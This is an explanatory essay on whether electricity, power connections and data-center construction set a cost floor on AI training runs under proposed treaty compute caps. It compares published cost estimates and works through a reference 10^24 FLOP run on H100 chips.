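# Electricity, power connections and data-center construction as a floor on AI training costs

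## Training caps and the physical inputs of a training run

Developers train an AI model by running a very large number of simple arithmetic operations, called FLOP (floating-point operations), on specialized chips in a data center. The total FLOP used is the standard measure of a training run's size. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, so several groups that fear very powerful AI have proposed a training-compute cap. This is an agreed limit, usually in an international treaty, on the total FLOP that anyone may use to train one model.

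A training cap limits the number of operations in a run, but their cost can still fall. Price-performance, the computation per second that each dollar of chip price buys, has risen for decades. If it keeps rising, more states and firms will be able to afford a run at the cap each year, and those that can will nearly be able to afford one above it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that improving hardware also creates a problem for inspectors, because the same quantity of compute fits in a smaller facility, which is harder to find.

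However, chips cannot run without a building, cooling and electricity, which may not get cheaper as fast as chips do. These inputs may keep the price of a training run up, or they may delay a late entrant, meaning a state or firm that wants to train a model at the cap but has not yet done so.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses data-center construction time to decide how much notice a state should give before it withdraws from a training cap. He considers an outsider that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build the facilities. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take twelve. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice, but warns that building times could shrink if the cap covers smaller sites.

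### The proposed caps

Miotti (2023) set out an early full treaty text in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. States would ban the development of any system above 10^24 FLOP, including military systems, and regulate developers of systems at or above 10^21 FLOP. The parties would review the upper threshold at least once a year, and Miotti expects it to fall as algorithms improve.

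The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Further training of an existing model would be limited to 10^23 FLOP. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s (the Nvidia chip that much of this literature uses as its unit), or the equivalent in other chips, would have to move into a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* gives a price of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s.

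MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the institute set the limit below the frontier of the time because nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous system would need. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A training run at the limit would cost "around a million dollars".

Scher and colleagues base their cost estimates on October 2025 rental prices for the B200, a later Nvidia chip. A rental price covers the chip, the building, the electricity and the owner's margin in one hourly rate, so it can't be used to work out how much of that million would remain if chips became nearly free.

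Other proposals use higher thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten later classed this as a ban, though the original passage describes a level that triggers closer scrutiny. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, sets a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP. It also limits the speed at which a model may run to 10^20 FLOP per second and requires reporting from 10^25 FLOP. Aguirre concedes that such caps will become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper. Koopmanschap and Barten also list 10^27 FLOP for *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and others. That is a thousand times the limit in Miotti's 2023 treaty.

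The level of the cap changes who counts as a late entrant. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, late entrants are parties for whom a million dollars, or the few buildings and cables needed for a run of that size, is still an obstacle, while under a cap of 10^27 FLOP they include most of the world's governments.

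A few proposals set no FLOP limit. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. Its definition covers any site used for AI at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cool its hardware with liquid. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to research on more capable models, and use 15% as an example. Neither proposal fixes the size of a training run, so this section's question applies to them in a different form.

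### From the power plant to the rack

A data center's electricity usually comes from a power plant, whose owner pays to build it and recovers the money through the price of each kilowatt-hour or a long contract with a large buyer. A transformer at the plant raises the voltage, because high-voltage lines lose less energy over distance. A utility or grid company owns the transmission lines. It normally spreads their cost over all its customers' bills, under rules that a regulator approves, but it may charge a large new customer for lines or upgrades that mainly serve that customer. Practice differs between countries and between neighboring utilities. Who should pay is also politically disputed. The Senate bill would lift its moratorium only after Congress passes laws ensuring, among other things, that new AI data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills.

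A substation near the site lowers the voltage again. A large data center often has its own substation, and the developer commonly pays for it, either directly or through a connection charge. Smaller transformers on the site then reduce the voltage to the few hundred volts that computing equipment can take. A backup system sits between these transformers and the computers, typically with batteries that carry the load for some minutes and diesel generators that then take over. The owner of the building pays for the on-site transformers and the backup system. A developer who only trains models could spend less on backup because a training run, unlike a hospital's records system, can save its progress and restart after an outage.

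The electricity goes to racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. A standard H100 server contains eight chips and has a maximum rating of 10.2 kilowatts, so two in one rack exceed the Senate bill's 20-kilowatt threshold. The chips' owner normally also buys the servers and the network equipment that connects them.

Almost all of the electricity turns into heat, and the equipment needed to remove it depends on the size of the site. At 10,000 H100s, Koopmanschap and Barten expect cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which only make economic sense above 5 to 10 megawatts. At 1,000 chips, air-cooled chillers of the kind found on hospitals and supermarkets are enough. A hundred chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary outdoor condensers.

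The facility cost covers the building, its electrical equipment and its cooling, but not chips or servers. A firm that owns its data center pays this cost up front, while one that leases space pays it as rent. A customer who rents chips by the hour pays a rate that includes a share of every cost from the power plant onward but doesn't itemize them.

### Power, energy and annualized cost

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, in kilowatts or megawatts. Energy is the total it uses over a period, in kilowatt-hours, megawatt-hours or gigawatt-hours (GWh). *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a benchmark run in which 64 servers, with 512 H100s between them, trained a version of GPT-3 for just under an hour. Each server drew 7.67 kilowatts on average, so the cluster drew about 490 kilowatts and used about 465 kilowatt-hours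 of energy. Running the same work for a month would use hundreds of times as much energy at the same power.

Energy and power lead to different costs and delays. Energy determines the operator's electricity bill, while power determines the size of the substation, transformers, chillers and grid connection. All of this equipment has to handle peak demand, and single servers in that run reached 8.45 kilowatts. A planner using the manufacturer's rating would reserve about 650 kilowatts for the same machines.

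Servers are only part of a site's load. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is all the electricity a data center uses divided by what its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.4, cooling, lighting and electrical losses use 0.4 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that a frontier site at peak load draws 2.44 times the power of its chips alone, so the chips account for about two-fifths of the total. That estimate is the product of three factors: 1.53 for the other parts of the server, 1.14 for switches and management computers, and 1.4 for the building. Epoch AI derived the first two from Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, and older equipment will differ somewhat.

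Purchase price similarly differs from annualized cost, which spreads a purchase over its years of use and includes the cost of capital. For a price P, a yearly cost of capital r and a life of n years, the annualized cost is P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). At a 10% cost of capital, $1 million of chips that last five years costs about $264,000 a year, while a $1 million building that lasts twenty years costs about $117,000 a year. Comparing only purchase prices would therefore understate the cost of these chips relative to the building by more than half.

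The price of a run is the number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) multiplied by the combined hourly cost of the chip, its share of the facility and its electricity. A fall in chip prices lowers only the first of those three costs. A faster chip cuts the number of chip-hours, but if it does ten times the work and draws ten times the power, the run needs as much electricity and cooling as before. At given prices for power and buildings, the infrastructure part of the cost falls when chips become more energy-efficient, meaning that they perform more computation per unit of electricity (measured in FLOP per joule). The dispute over a cost floor is largely about how fast this efficiency improves.

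### The reference run

One example, a training run of 10^24 FLOP on H100 chips, makes the competing claims comparable. That amount of compute is the lowest threshold among the proposed bans.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. No real run sustains that speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilization is the share of peak speed that training achieves. At the 40% assumed for the reference run, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so 10^24 FLOP takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds. That is about 694,000 chip-hours, or 79 years on one chip.

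At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including all overhead, those hours consume about 970,000 kilowatt-hours, so the reference run needs roughly 1 GWh. That is about 10^18 FLOP per kilowatt-hour. Energy scales in proportion to compute, so the same chips would need about 10 GWh for 10^25 FLOP and about 1,000 GWh for 10^27.

The power a training run needs depends on how long the developer is willing to wait. Seventy-nine chips would finish in a year on about 0.11 megawatts, while 965 chips would finish in thirty days on about 1.35 megawatts. At the roughly $31,000 per chip implied by MIRI's hardware figure, the chips would cost about $2.5 million for the year-long run and about $30 million for the thirty-day run. The annualized cost of the chip-hours is about $650,000 in both cases, provided that the chips last five years, the cost of capital is 10% and the faster developer has other work for the hardware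 afterward.

The figure of 1.4 kilowatts is reasonably close to what measurement suggests. The 7.67 kilowatts that Newkirk and colleagues report works out to 0.96 kilowatts per chip, including a share of the network. Multiplying by Epoch AI's peak PUE of 1.4 gives 1.34 kilowatts, and multiplying again by 1.14 for other computing equipment, some of which the measurement already includes, gives 1.53. Starting from the server's maximum rating would give about 2 kilowatts. Newkirk and colleagues found that even demanding workloads averaged no more than 76% of that rating, so the lower figures are a better guide to energy use.

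| Assumption changed | Chip-hours | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilization, 1.4 kW per chip) | 694,000 | 0.97 GWh |
| Utilization of 30% | 926,000 | 1.30 GWh |
| Utilization of 50% | 556,000 | 0.78 GWh |
| 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization | 278,000 | 0.39 GWh |
| Maximum rated power (2 kW per chip) | 694,000 | 1.4 GWh |

The number format makes the largest difference in the table. An H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, which explains why MIRI's estimate seems to conflict with the table. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 730 days, or only about 280,000 chip-hours. This matches the result of using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, as Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates. Treaty wording could change the result even more. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, and the H100 is around fifteen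 times slower in 32-bit than in 16-bit, so negotiators would have to decide how to count operations in the shorter formats.

Utilization matters less, and its effect on energy is smaller than the table suggests, because a chip draws less power while it waits for data. But power falls much less than utilization does. In an image-recognition run with chips busy only 36% of the time, Newkirk and colleagues measured 4.6 kilowatts per server, still about 60% of what a language model drew.

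The choice of chip may matter more than all of these factors. The H100 went on sale in 2022. A late entrant with newer hardware would need fewer chip-hours and less electricity for the same 10^24 FLOP, while one limited by export controls to older or weaker chips would need more of both.

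## The view that chips dominate the bill

One view is that electricity and buildings are a small part of the cost of training, so cheaper chips will reduce the cost of a run at the cap almost in proportion. Ostrovsky concludes in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch AI overview from July 2026, that operators who are prepared to pay for chips can probably pay for power too. Published cost estimates largely support this view, but only if "chips" includes the servers and networks around them, and some of the best-known estimates leave out the building.

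### Hardware and electricity

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the training cost of 41 models, each among the ten largest by compute when it came out. They calculated the electricity bill for a run by multiplying five numbers:

electricity cost = price per kilowatt-hour × rated power × average share of rated power × PUE × chip-hours

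The price is the average industrial rate in the year the developer published the model. Hardware rarely draws its full rated power, so the third term reduces the rated figure to 75% for GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells) and 43% for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. For PUE, Cottier and colleagues used 1.1 at the largest cloud companies and 1.25 elsewhere. Without PUE, the method gives 0.96 kilowatts for an H100, which matches the measurement by Newkirk and colleagues.

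The hardware cost takes more judgment, because the chips are still worth something when the run ends. Cottier and colleagues charged each run only for the value its hardware lost in the meantime. They assumed that value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or 28%, because newer chips were improving in price-performance at that pace. The charge is then approximately

hardware cost = value per chip at the start × chip-hours / 8,760 × 0.32

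where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10. A new $31,000 chip that trains for a full year costs the run about $10,000. If the chip is already a year old, it starts at about $22,500 and costs the run about $7,200. The formula includes no interest on the money tied up in the hardware, which makes the hardware look somewhat cheaper than it is.

When Cottier and colleagues knew only the price of a bare chip, they multiplied it by 1.64 to estimate the cost of its share of a complete server, and by another 1.23 to include the network between servers. Each dollar spent on chips therefore requires about another dollar of other equipment. On average across the models, chips made up 44% of the cost of hardware and electricity, so a fall in chip prices alone would leave more than half of that cost unchanged. The rest of the server made up 29%, the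 network 17% and electricity 9%.

The team added the cost of experiments and research staff for four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to reproduce GPT-3). Hardware made up 47–64% of the total, staff 29–49% and electricity 2–6%. Leaving out staff equity raised the electricity share only slightly, to 2–7%.

Cottier and colleagues consider the dollar amounts behind these shares accurate to within a factor of three or four for GPU-trained models. For OPT-175B, their method gives about $700,000, while Meta's training logbook records a cost of $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million in all. If the method undercounts hardware costs, electricity's share is even lower than they found.

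A much larger run gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Each chip draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.03 for the other computing hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by three-quarters because average draw is below the peak. That makes about 1.28 kilowatts per chip, or 310 GWh for the run. At rental prices of around $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $490 million.

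At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bottom of the price range that Epoch AI considers likely, 310 GWh costs about $25 million, or 5% of the total. A price in the middle of the range puts electricity near 8%. At the top, 20 cents, it would cost $62 million, or 13%, which is still far less than the hardware. xAI seems to have powered the site mainly with mobile gas turbines, so a grid price is only a stand-in for what it paid.

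### Staff and experiments

More recent company accounts suggest that staff costs remain large, though perhaps at the low end of the 2024 range. Epoch AI compiled the 2025 spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their stock-market listing documents. In the first nine months of the year, MiniMax spent $142 million on computing for research and development and $48 million on staff, so staff made up 25% of the two combined. In the first half, Z.ai spent $183 million on computing and $72 million on staff, a staff share of 28%. Press reports on Anthropic suggest about $4.1 billion for training and $2.9 billion for staff and all other expenses together, which puts its staff share at 41% or less.

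Counting these salaries makes electricity and buildings a smaller share of the total cost. If staff account for 30% of a program's cost and computing for the rest, and infrastructure is 28% of the computing cost, then infrastructure is about 20% of the total.

Developers also use a lot of compute before the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimated from a few cases that the whole development of a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone add about 14% to the compute of the main run. Smaller models took up 63% of the compute for BLOOM, an openly released language model. OPT-175B's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run, and one estimate for Meta as a whole put experimentation at half the amount of training.

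That range now looks low for a whole company's spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared companies' research computing budgets with the cost of the models they released. Final runs made up 9.6% of the budget at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, so the full budgets were about ten, four and eight times the cost of the final runs.

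The two sets of figures measure somewhat different things. A company's research budget includes basic research and models it never releases, whereas Cottier and colleagues estimated the compute behind a single model. Denain and Wu also count dollars rather than FLOP, and a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Denain and Wu's cost estimates for the final runs assume rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and a utilization of 15–35% for most training.

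A late entrant could in principle skip many experiments by copying methods the leaders have already tested. MiniMax's higher percentage fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's figure also drops to about 12% without its video models. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

The multiple, whatever its correct value, applies to the whole computing bill. Experiments use the same kinds of chips, buildings and electricity as the final run, so they raise a program's cost without raising infrastructure's share of it. If anything, electricity's share falls slightly, because idle chips draw less power but cost just as much to own.

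### The cost of the building

Cottier and colleagues list data-center infrastructure outside the training cluster among the costs they leave out. Their formula includes the electricity that chillers use, but not the cost of the chillers, the transformers or the building. Their 2–6% is therefore the share for electricity alone, and quoting it as the share for "power and infrastructure" leaves out infrastructure, the larger of the two costs.

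Epoch AI included the building in a 2026 cost model of a typical American data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment. Epoch assumed that a large cloud company owns the site, the servers are Nvidia GB200 systems and all the electricity comes from the grid. The estimated annual cost is $8.5 million per megawatt, or $8.5 billion for the whole site.

For electricity, Epoch AI assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its rated power on average, that PUE is 1.14 and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. Over a year this gives

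1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 = about $590 million

or 7% of the annual cost. The PUE here is an average for specialized AI sites. At the 1.4 that Epoch AI uses for a frontier site at peak load, the bill would be about $730 million. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour it would be nearly $1.1 billion, or 12% of the correspondingly higher total.

The facility's share follows from the model's other totals. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion for construction and equipment and $0.9 billion a year for operations, so $7.6 billion of the annual cost is annualized capital. To annualize a purchase, Epoch AI multiplies its price by 0.24 for servers and network equipment and by 0.13 for the facility, which lasts longer. If x is the purchase price of the servers and network in billions of dollars, then

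0.24x + 0.13 × (38 − x) = 7.6

and x is about 24. That leaves about $14 billion for the facility, including its substations, outside cabling and land. Its annualized cost is $1.8 billion, or 21% of the total. The two multipliers are rounded, and the rounding alone could move this share by three or four percentage points in either direction.

Electricity and the facility together account for 28%. Servers account for 60%, according to Epoch AI, and the network brings the total for computing equipment to 68%.

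These shares depend heavily on how long the servers last. Epoch AI calculates that the site would cost about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasted three years, and about $7 billion if it lasted seven. The facility and the electricity cost the same in every case.

| Share of annual cost | Standard life ($8.5 billion) | 3-year life ($13 billion) | 7-year life ($7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
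| Servers and network | 68% | 79% | 61% |
| Facility | 21% | 14% | 26% |
| Electricity | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and other | 4% | 2% | 4% |

The argument that chips dominate the bill is therefore strongest when chips go out of date quickly. A company competing at the frontier may have to replace its hardware after a few years, even if it still works. A state that only wants to train at a fixed cap has less reason to replace working servers. It could run them until they fail, and infrastructure might then be a third of its annual cost.

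### Construction budgets

Estimates of construction spending seem at first to give infrastructure a larger role. They count purchase prices, not annualized costs.

Epoch AI puts a typical frontier site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes to computing hardware. The brokerage Bernstein estimates $35 billion per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) prices a training campus that draws 200 megawatts at $8.2 billion, with $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for additional power infrastructure. Goldman Sachs projects $765 billion of worldwide AI investment in 2026, with $494 billion for computing, $232 billion for data centers and $39 billion for power.

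| Estimate | What it covers | Computing equipment's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, typical site | $44 billion per GW of server power | 68% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | $41 billion per GW of total power | 68% |
| Goldman Sachs | $765 billion of investment in 2026 | 65% |
| Epoch AI, 1 GW model | $38 billion per GW of computing equipment | about 64% |
| Bernstein | $35 billion per GW | 58% |

Bernstein's analysts estimate that each rack requires $3.4 million of computing hardware and $2.5 million of physical infrastructure, a split of 58% to 42%. Their individual items give computing a similar share, about 57% of spending, with GPUs at 39%, networking at about 13%, other processors at about 3% and storage at no more than 1.5%. Mechanical and electrical systems are close to one-third of spending, but computing doesn't take the other two-thirds, because the remaining tenth or so presumably goes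 to the building shell, the site and the labor.

Newer chips explain part of the range. Bernstein priced racks of Nvidia's GB200, while Van Nieuwerburgh used the later GB300, which costs about $4 million per rack. A more expensive rack in a similar building raises computing's share of the cost. Nvidia has quoted $50–60 billion per gigawatt, which Bernstein attributes to higher prices for future chips.

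Goldman Sachs's 65% figure for computing's share is higher than a newcomer should expect, for a different reason. Goldman Sachs assumes that 15% of the data-center space needed in 2026 already exists, and leaves it out of the spending. A newcomer with no suitable buildings would have to build all of its space, which would lower computing's share to about 61%.

Goldman Sachs and Van Nieuwerburgh both put new power supply at about 5% of the investment. Goldman Sachs assumes it costs $2,500 per kilowatt, compared with $15,000 per kilowatt for the data center. Construction prices are rising, but the cost of power supply in these budgets could double and still be a small part of the total.

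The budgets and the annual accounts are compatible because computing equipment has to be replaced sooner than the rest of the data center, which raises its share of annual costs. In Epoch AI's 1 GW model, computing equipment is about 64% of the purchase price but 76% of the annualized capital cost. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon also expects servers and networking to make up a larger share of the true economic cost than of the construction budget.

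The same reasoning suggests that location has little effect on price. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modeled a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. Computing equipment is most of the capital cost and sells for similar prices worldwide, so differences in land and labor costs have a small effect on the total. In the United States, doubling the price of electricity would cost the owner $441 million over the life of a site worth about $10 billion, or a little over 4% of its value. The study found that delay mattered more than any of these prices.

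### The price of the reference run

The reference run's 694,000 chip-hours cost about $650,000 in hardware, and its 970,000 kilowatt-hours cost about $81,000 at Epoch AI's price of 8.34 cents.

The cost of the facility depends on rated power, which is about 1.45 kilowatts per H100. That figure includes the chip's share of the server's rated power, plus 14% for switches and management computers. Epoch AI's totals imply that each kilowatt of computing equipment adds about $1,800 a year in facility costs and about $310 a year in other operating costs.

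| Item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $650,000 | 67% |
| Facility | $207,000 | 21% |
| Electricity | $81,000 | 8% |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and other | $36,000 | 4% |
| Total | $974,000 | 100% |

This is close to MIRI's "around a million dollars" for a run at its limit. The shares nearly match those of the 1 GW model, partly because the facility figure comes from that model. The hardware price may not cover the network between servers. Adding the 23% that Cottier and colleagues allow for it would raise the hardware cost to about $800,000 and the total to about $1.1 million. An earlier version of Epoch AI's model, for a 100-megawatt site with H100s, came to $10.8 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, the reference run would cost about $1.2 million.

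A developer who rents would pay about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. The difference covers the owner's profit and the hours when nobody rents the chips. Cottier and colleagues found a wider gap in their own data, where costs based on rental prices were on average about twice as high as their estimates for owned hardware.

Higher electricity prices have little effect on these totals. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than twice the American rate in Epoch AI's model, the electricity would cost $194,000 and the whole run about $1.1 million. A party that can afford the chips is unlikely to abandon the run over the extra $113,000. The proportions stay the same at a higher cap if the hardware and prices don't change. A run of 10^27 FLOP on H100s would cost about $650 million for hardware time and $290 million for the facility and electricity.

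Experiments would add far more to the cost than expensive electricity would. With the median multiple of 2.2 from Cottier and colleagues, the computing for the whole program would cost about $2.1 million. With the multiples Denain and Wu found, it would cost between $4 million and $10 million, excluding salaries.

An owner who starts with nothing also needs much more money up front than the run itself costs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while hardware and electricity for the run itself came to $40 million. For the thirty-day version of the reference run, a late entrant would need $30 million for chips and about $19 million for 1.4 megawatts of facility, which makes infrastructure 39% of the investment. The annual shares apply only if the owner has other work for the site after the run or can sell it.

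Whether chips are the largest cost also depends on Nvidia's profit margin. Bernstein estimates that Nvidia keeps about 70% of its sales as gross profit, and that this profit makes up about 29% of all spending on AI data centers. Cottier and colleagues put the manufacturing cost of an H100 cluster at $8,665 per chip, excluding research and development. If a late entrant could get the hardware at that price, the reference run's hardware cost would fall to about $181,000, less than the $207,000 for the facility. The facility and electricity would then make up 57% of the run's total cost of about $505,000.

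## The view that buildings and power set a cost floor

If late entrants could buy H100s at manufacturing cost, the facility and electricity would already make up more than half of the price of the reference run. Some people in the industry expect the whole market to move in that direction. They argue that land, copper and electricity, unlike chips, can't become almost free, so these inputs put a floor under the price of computation.

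Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted at a Senate hearing on May 8, 2025, that robots will make chips and network equipment "cheaper and cheaper" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). "But an electron is an electron," he told Senator Ted Budd, and eventually "the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy." In his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published a month later, Altman links this convergence to automating data-center production. Electricity would be the only large cost left only if both buildings and chips became very cheap.

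Maryam Khan Cope proposes a related idea, "Watt's Law", in *The Rise of "Watt's Law" and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, an essay published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Under this law, AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole computing system. Her evidence includes a warning from ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, that "energy use could set a ceiling on training capability". This ceiling is a limit on how much computation a country can do, rather than a minimum cost, and it would hold even if electricity were cheap. Cope's law also includes efficiency, and a more efficient system needs less power for the same training run, which lowers the cost floor.

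### What cheaper chips leave unchanged

The argument fits in one formula:

cost per FLOP = (annualized chip cost + annualized facility cost + electricity) / FLOP per year

For the reference run, one H100 with its share of a server costs about $8,200 a year. It needs 1.45 kilowatts of facility capacity, which costs about $16,400 to build at $11.3 million per megawatt, a global average explained below. Epoch AI's multiplier of 0.13 turns that into $2,100 a year. Electricity adds about $1,000. At 40% utilization the chip performs 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so

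($8,200 + $2,100 + $1,000) / (1.26 × 10^22) = about 9 × 10^−19 dollars per FLOP

or $900,000 for the run, before maintenance and staff.

Only the $8,200 depends directly on the price of chips. Halving the price of an H100 would cut the cost of the run by 36%, and halving it again would cut the remaining cost by 28%. Each further halving saves less, and the total never falls below the $3,100 for the facility and electricity.

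A chip that did twice the work at the same price and power would halve every part of the cost, so the floor is fixed only for a given energy efficiency.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, uses the cost floor to argue that some customers should refuse free chips. In a September 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post, the investor Brad Gerstner asked how buyers could still prefer Nvidia if its competitors charged nothing. Huang replied that "the land, power and shell is already $15 billion". In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, he put the total cost of a one-gigawatt site at $50–60 billion, including $15–17 billion for infrastructure.

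Those numbers support a weaker claim than Huang's. If the site costs $55 billion, including $16 billion for infrastructure, then with Epoch AI's multipliers and electricity price, the computing equipment costs about $9.4 billion a year, the infrastructure $2.1 billion and the electricity $0.6 billion. An owner with free equipment would pay $2.7 billion a year instead of $12 billion. Nvidia's equipment would have to do about 4.5 times as much work per watt as the free equipment to be cheaper per FLOP.

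Huang says Nvidia's Blackwell chips beat the H100's generation by a factor of 30, which would be more than enough to outweigh getting other chips for free. But he also gives the example of a system with only twice the performance per watt, and at that ratio the free chips are cheaper. In that case, his argument depends on power being so scarce that an operator has to earn as much revenue as possible from every gigawatt. A state that wants one training run at a fixed cap doesn't need to maximize revenue, so inefficient free chips would be a good deal if it has enough power.

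### The price of the physical parts

Data centers have become more expensive to build even as computation has become cheaper. The property-services company JLL reports in its *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* that the global average construction cost rose 7% a year, from $7.7 million per megawatt in 2020 to $10.7 million in 2025. It forecasts $11.3 million for 2026. Cope cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing speed a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years.

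The average in JLL's *2026 average data center construction costs in the largest global markets* (2025) is for a fairly plain building, a 50-megawatt, air-cooled site with one tenant. It covers the shell and core but not land or computing equipment.

Other indexes also show costs rising, but at different rates. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* (2025) reports that the cost per watt of an air-cooled site rose 9.0% in the consultancy's 2024 index and 5.5% in 2025. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* reports that the property company Cushman & Wakefield found a 21% increase in the United States and Canada between late 2024 and its 2026 guide, against general inflation of roughly 5%. That is around 11% a year. The Cushman & Wakefield figure covers the whole cost of a new site, including land and contingencies, in the region with the most construction,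 so it should rise faster than a global index of building costs.

Electrical equipment accounts for much of the increase. It makes up 54% of the construction cost of an air-cooled American data center in Turner & Townsend's breakdown, and its prices have risen sharply.

| Item | Price increase, December 2021 to early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Switchgear (switches and breakers for large currents) | 60% |
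| Copper | 46% |
| Generators and motors | 33% |
| Cooling equipment | 32% |
| Transformers | 29% |

These figures also come from Cushman & Wakefield's guide. Most of the increase in copper seems to be recent, since The Information reports a 45% rise in 2025 alone.

Liquid cooling adds 7–10% to the cost of a comparable American building, according to Turner & Townsend. The consultancy's breakdown implies that mechanical equipment, which includes cooling, costs about 60% more per watt, while the shell costs about 30% less because denser racks take up less floor space. H100 servers can run on air cooling, so the reference run avoids the premium, but a developer who wants the newest racks may have to pay it. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* puts the most demanding builds at $14–16 million per megawatt.

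Substations and grid connections are harder to price because their cost depends on the site and some benchmarks omit part of it. KPMG's *Global data centre cost benchmarks* excludes major grid reinforcements. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus budget works out to $2 million per megawatt for additional power infrastructure, which would raise the reference run's share by about $30,000. Land prices also include some of the cost of a connection. Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026) describes land values "diverging sharply" between sites with and without power.

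Commercial electricity rates in the United States barely moved from 2010 through 2020, according to JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (2025), but have risen since. Virginia also introduced a consumption tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour in July 2026, which CBRE's *State of the Market* lists among a wave of state charges on large users. The tax would add 13% to the electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour in Epoch AI's model, but only about $11,000 to the cost of the reference run.

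For a late entrant, location affects construction costs more than one year's inflation does. Turner & Townsend's index lists costs of $15.2 million per megawatt in Tokyo, $10.8 million in Paris and $9.5 million in Charlotte, North Carolina. In mainland China, a mid-range building costs $7.1 million per megawatt, according to Cushman & Wakefield figures reported by TechNode Global. Building may cost more at first in countries without a data-center industry. Lagos entered Turner & Townsend's 2024 index as the seventh most expensive market in the world, because developers had to bring in suppliers and skills. A year later it ranked 27th, at $10.5 million.

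### The reference run with free chips

Suppose a developer gets its servers and network for nothing and finishes the reference run in 100 days. It needs 289 H100s and 0.42 megawatts of facility capacity. The facility's share of the cost is

0.42 MW × $11.3 million × 0.13 × 100/365 = about $169,000

and the electricity costs $81,000, for a total of $250,000. Spread over the run, that is 36 cents per chip-hour, compared with a rental price of around $2. Maintenance, staff and taxes would add about $36,000.

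The computation for a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs a hundred times as much as for one of 10^24 FLOP if the chips and prices stay the same. Finishing it in 100 days would take about 28,900 H100s and 42 megawatts.

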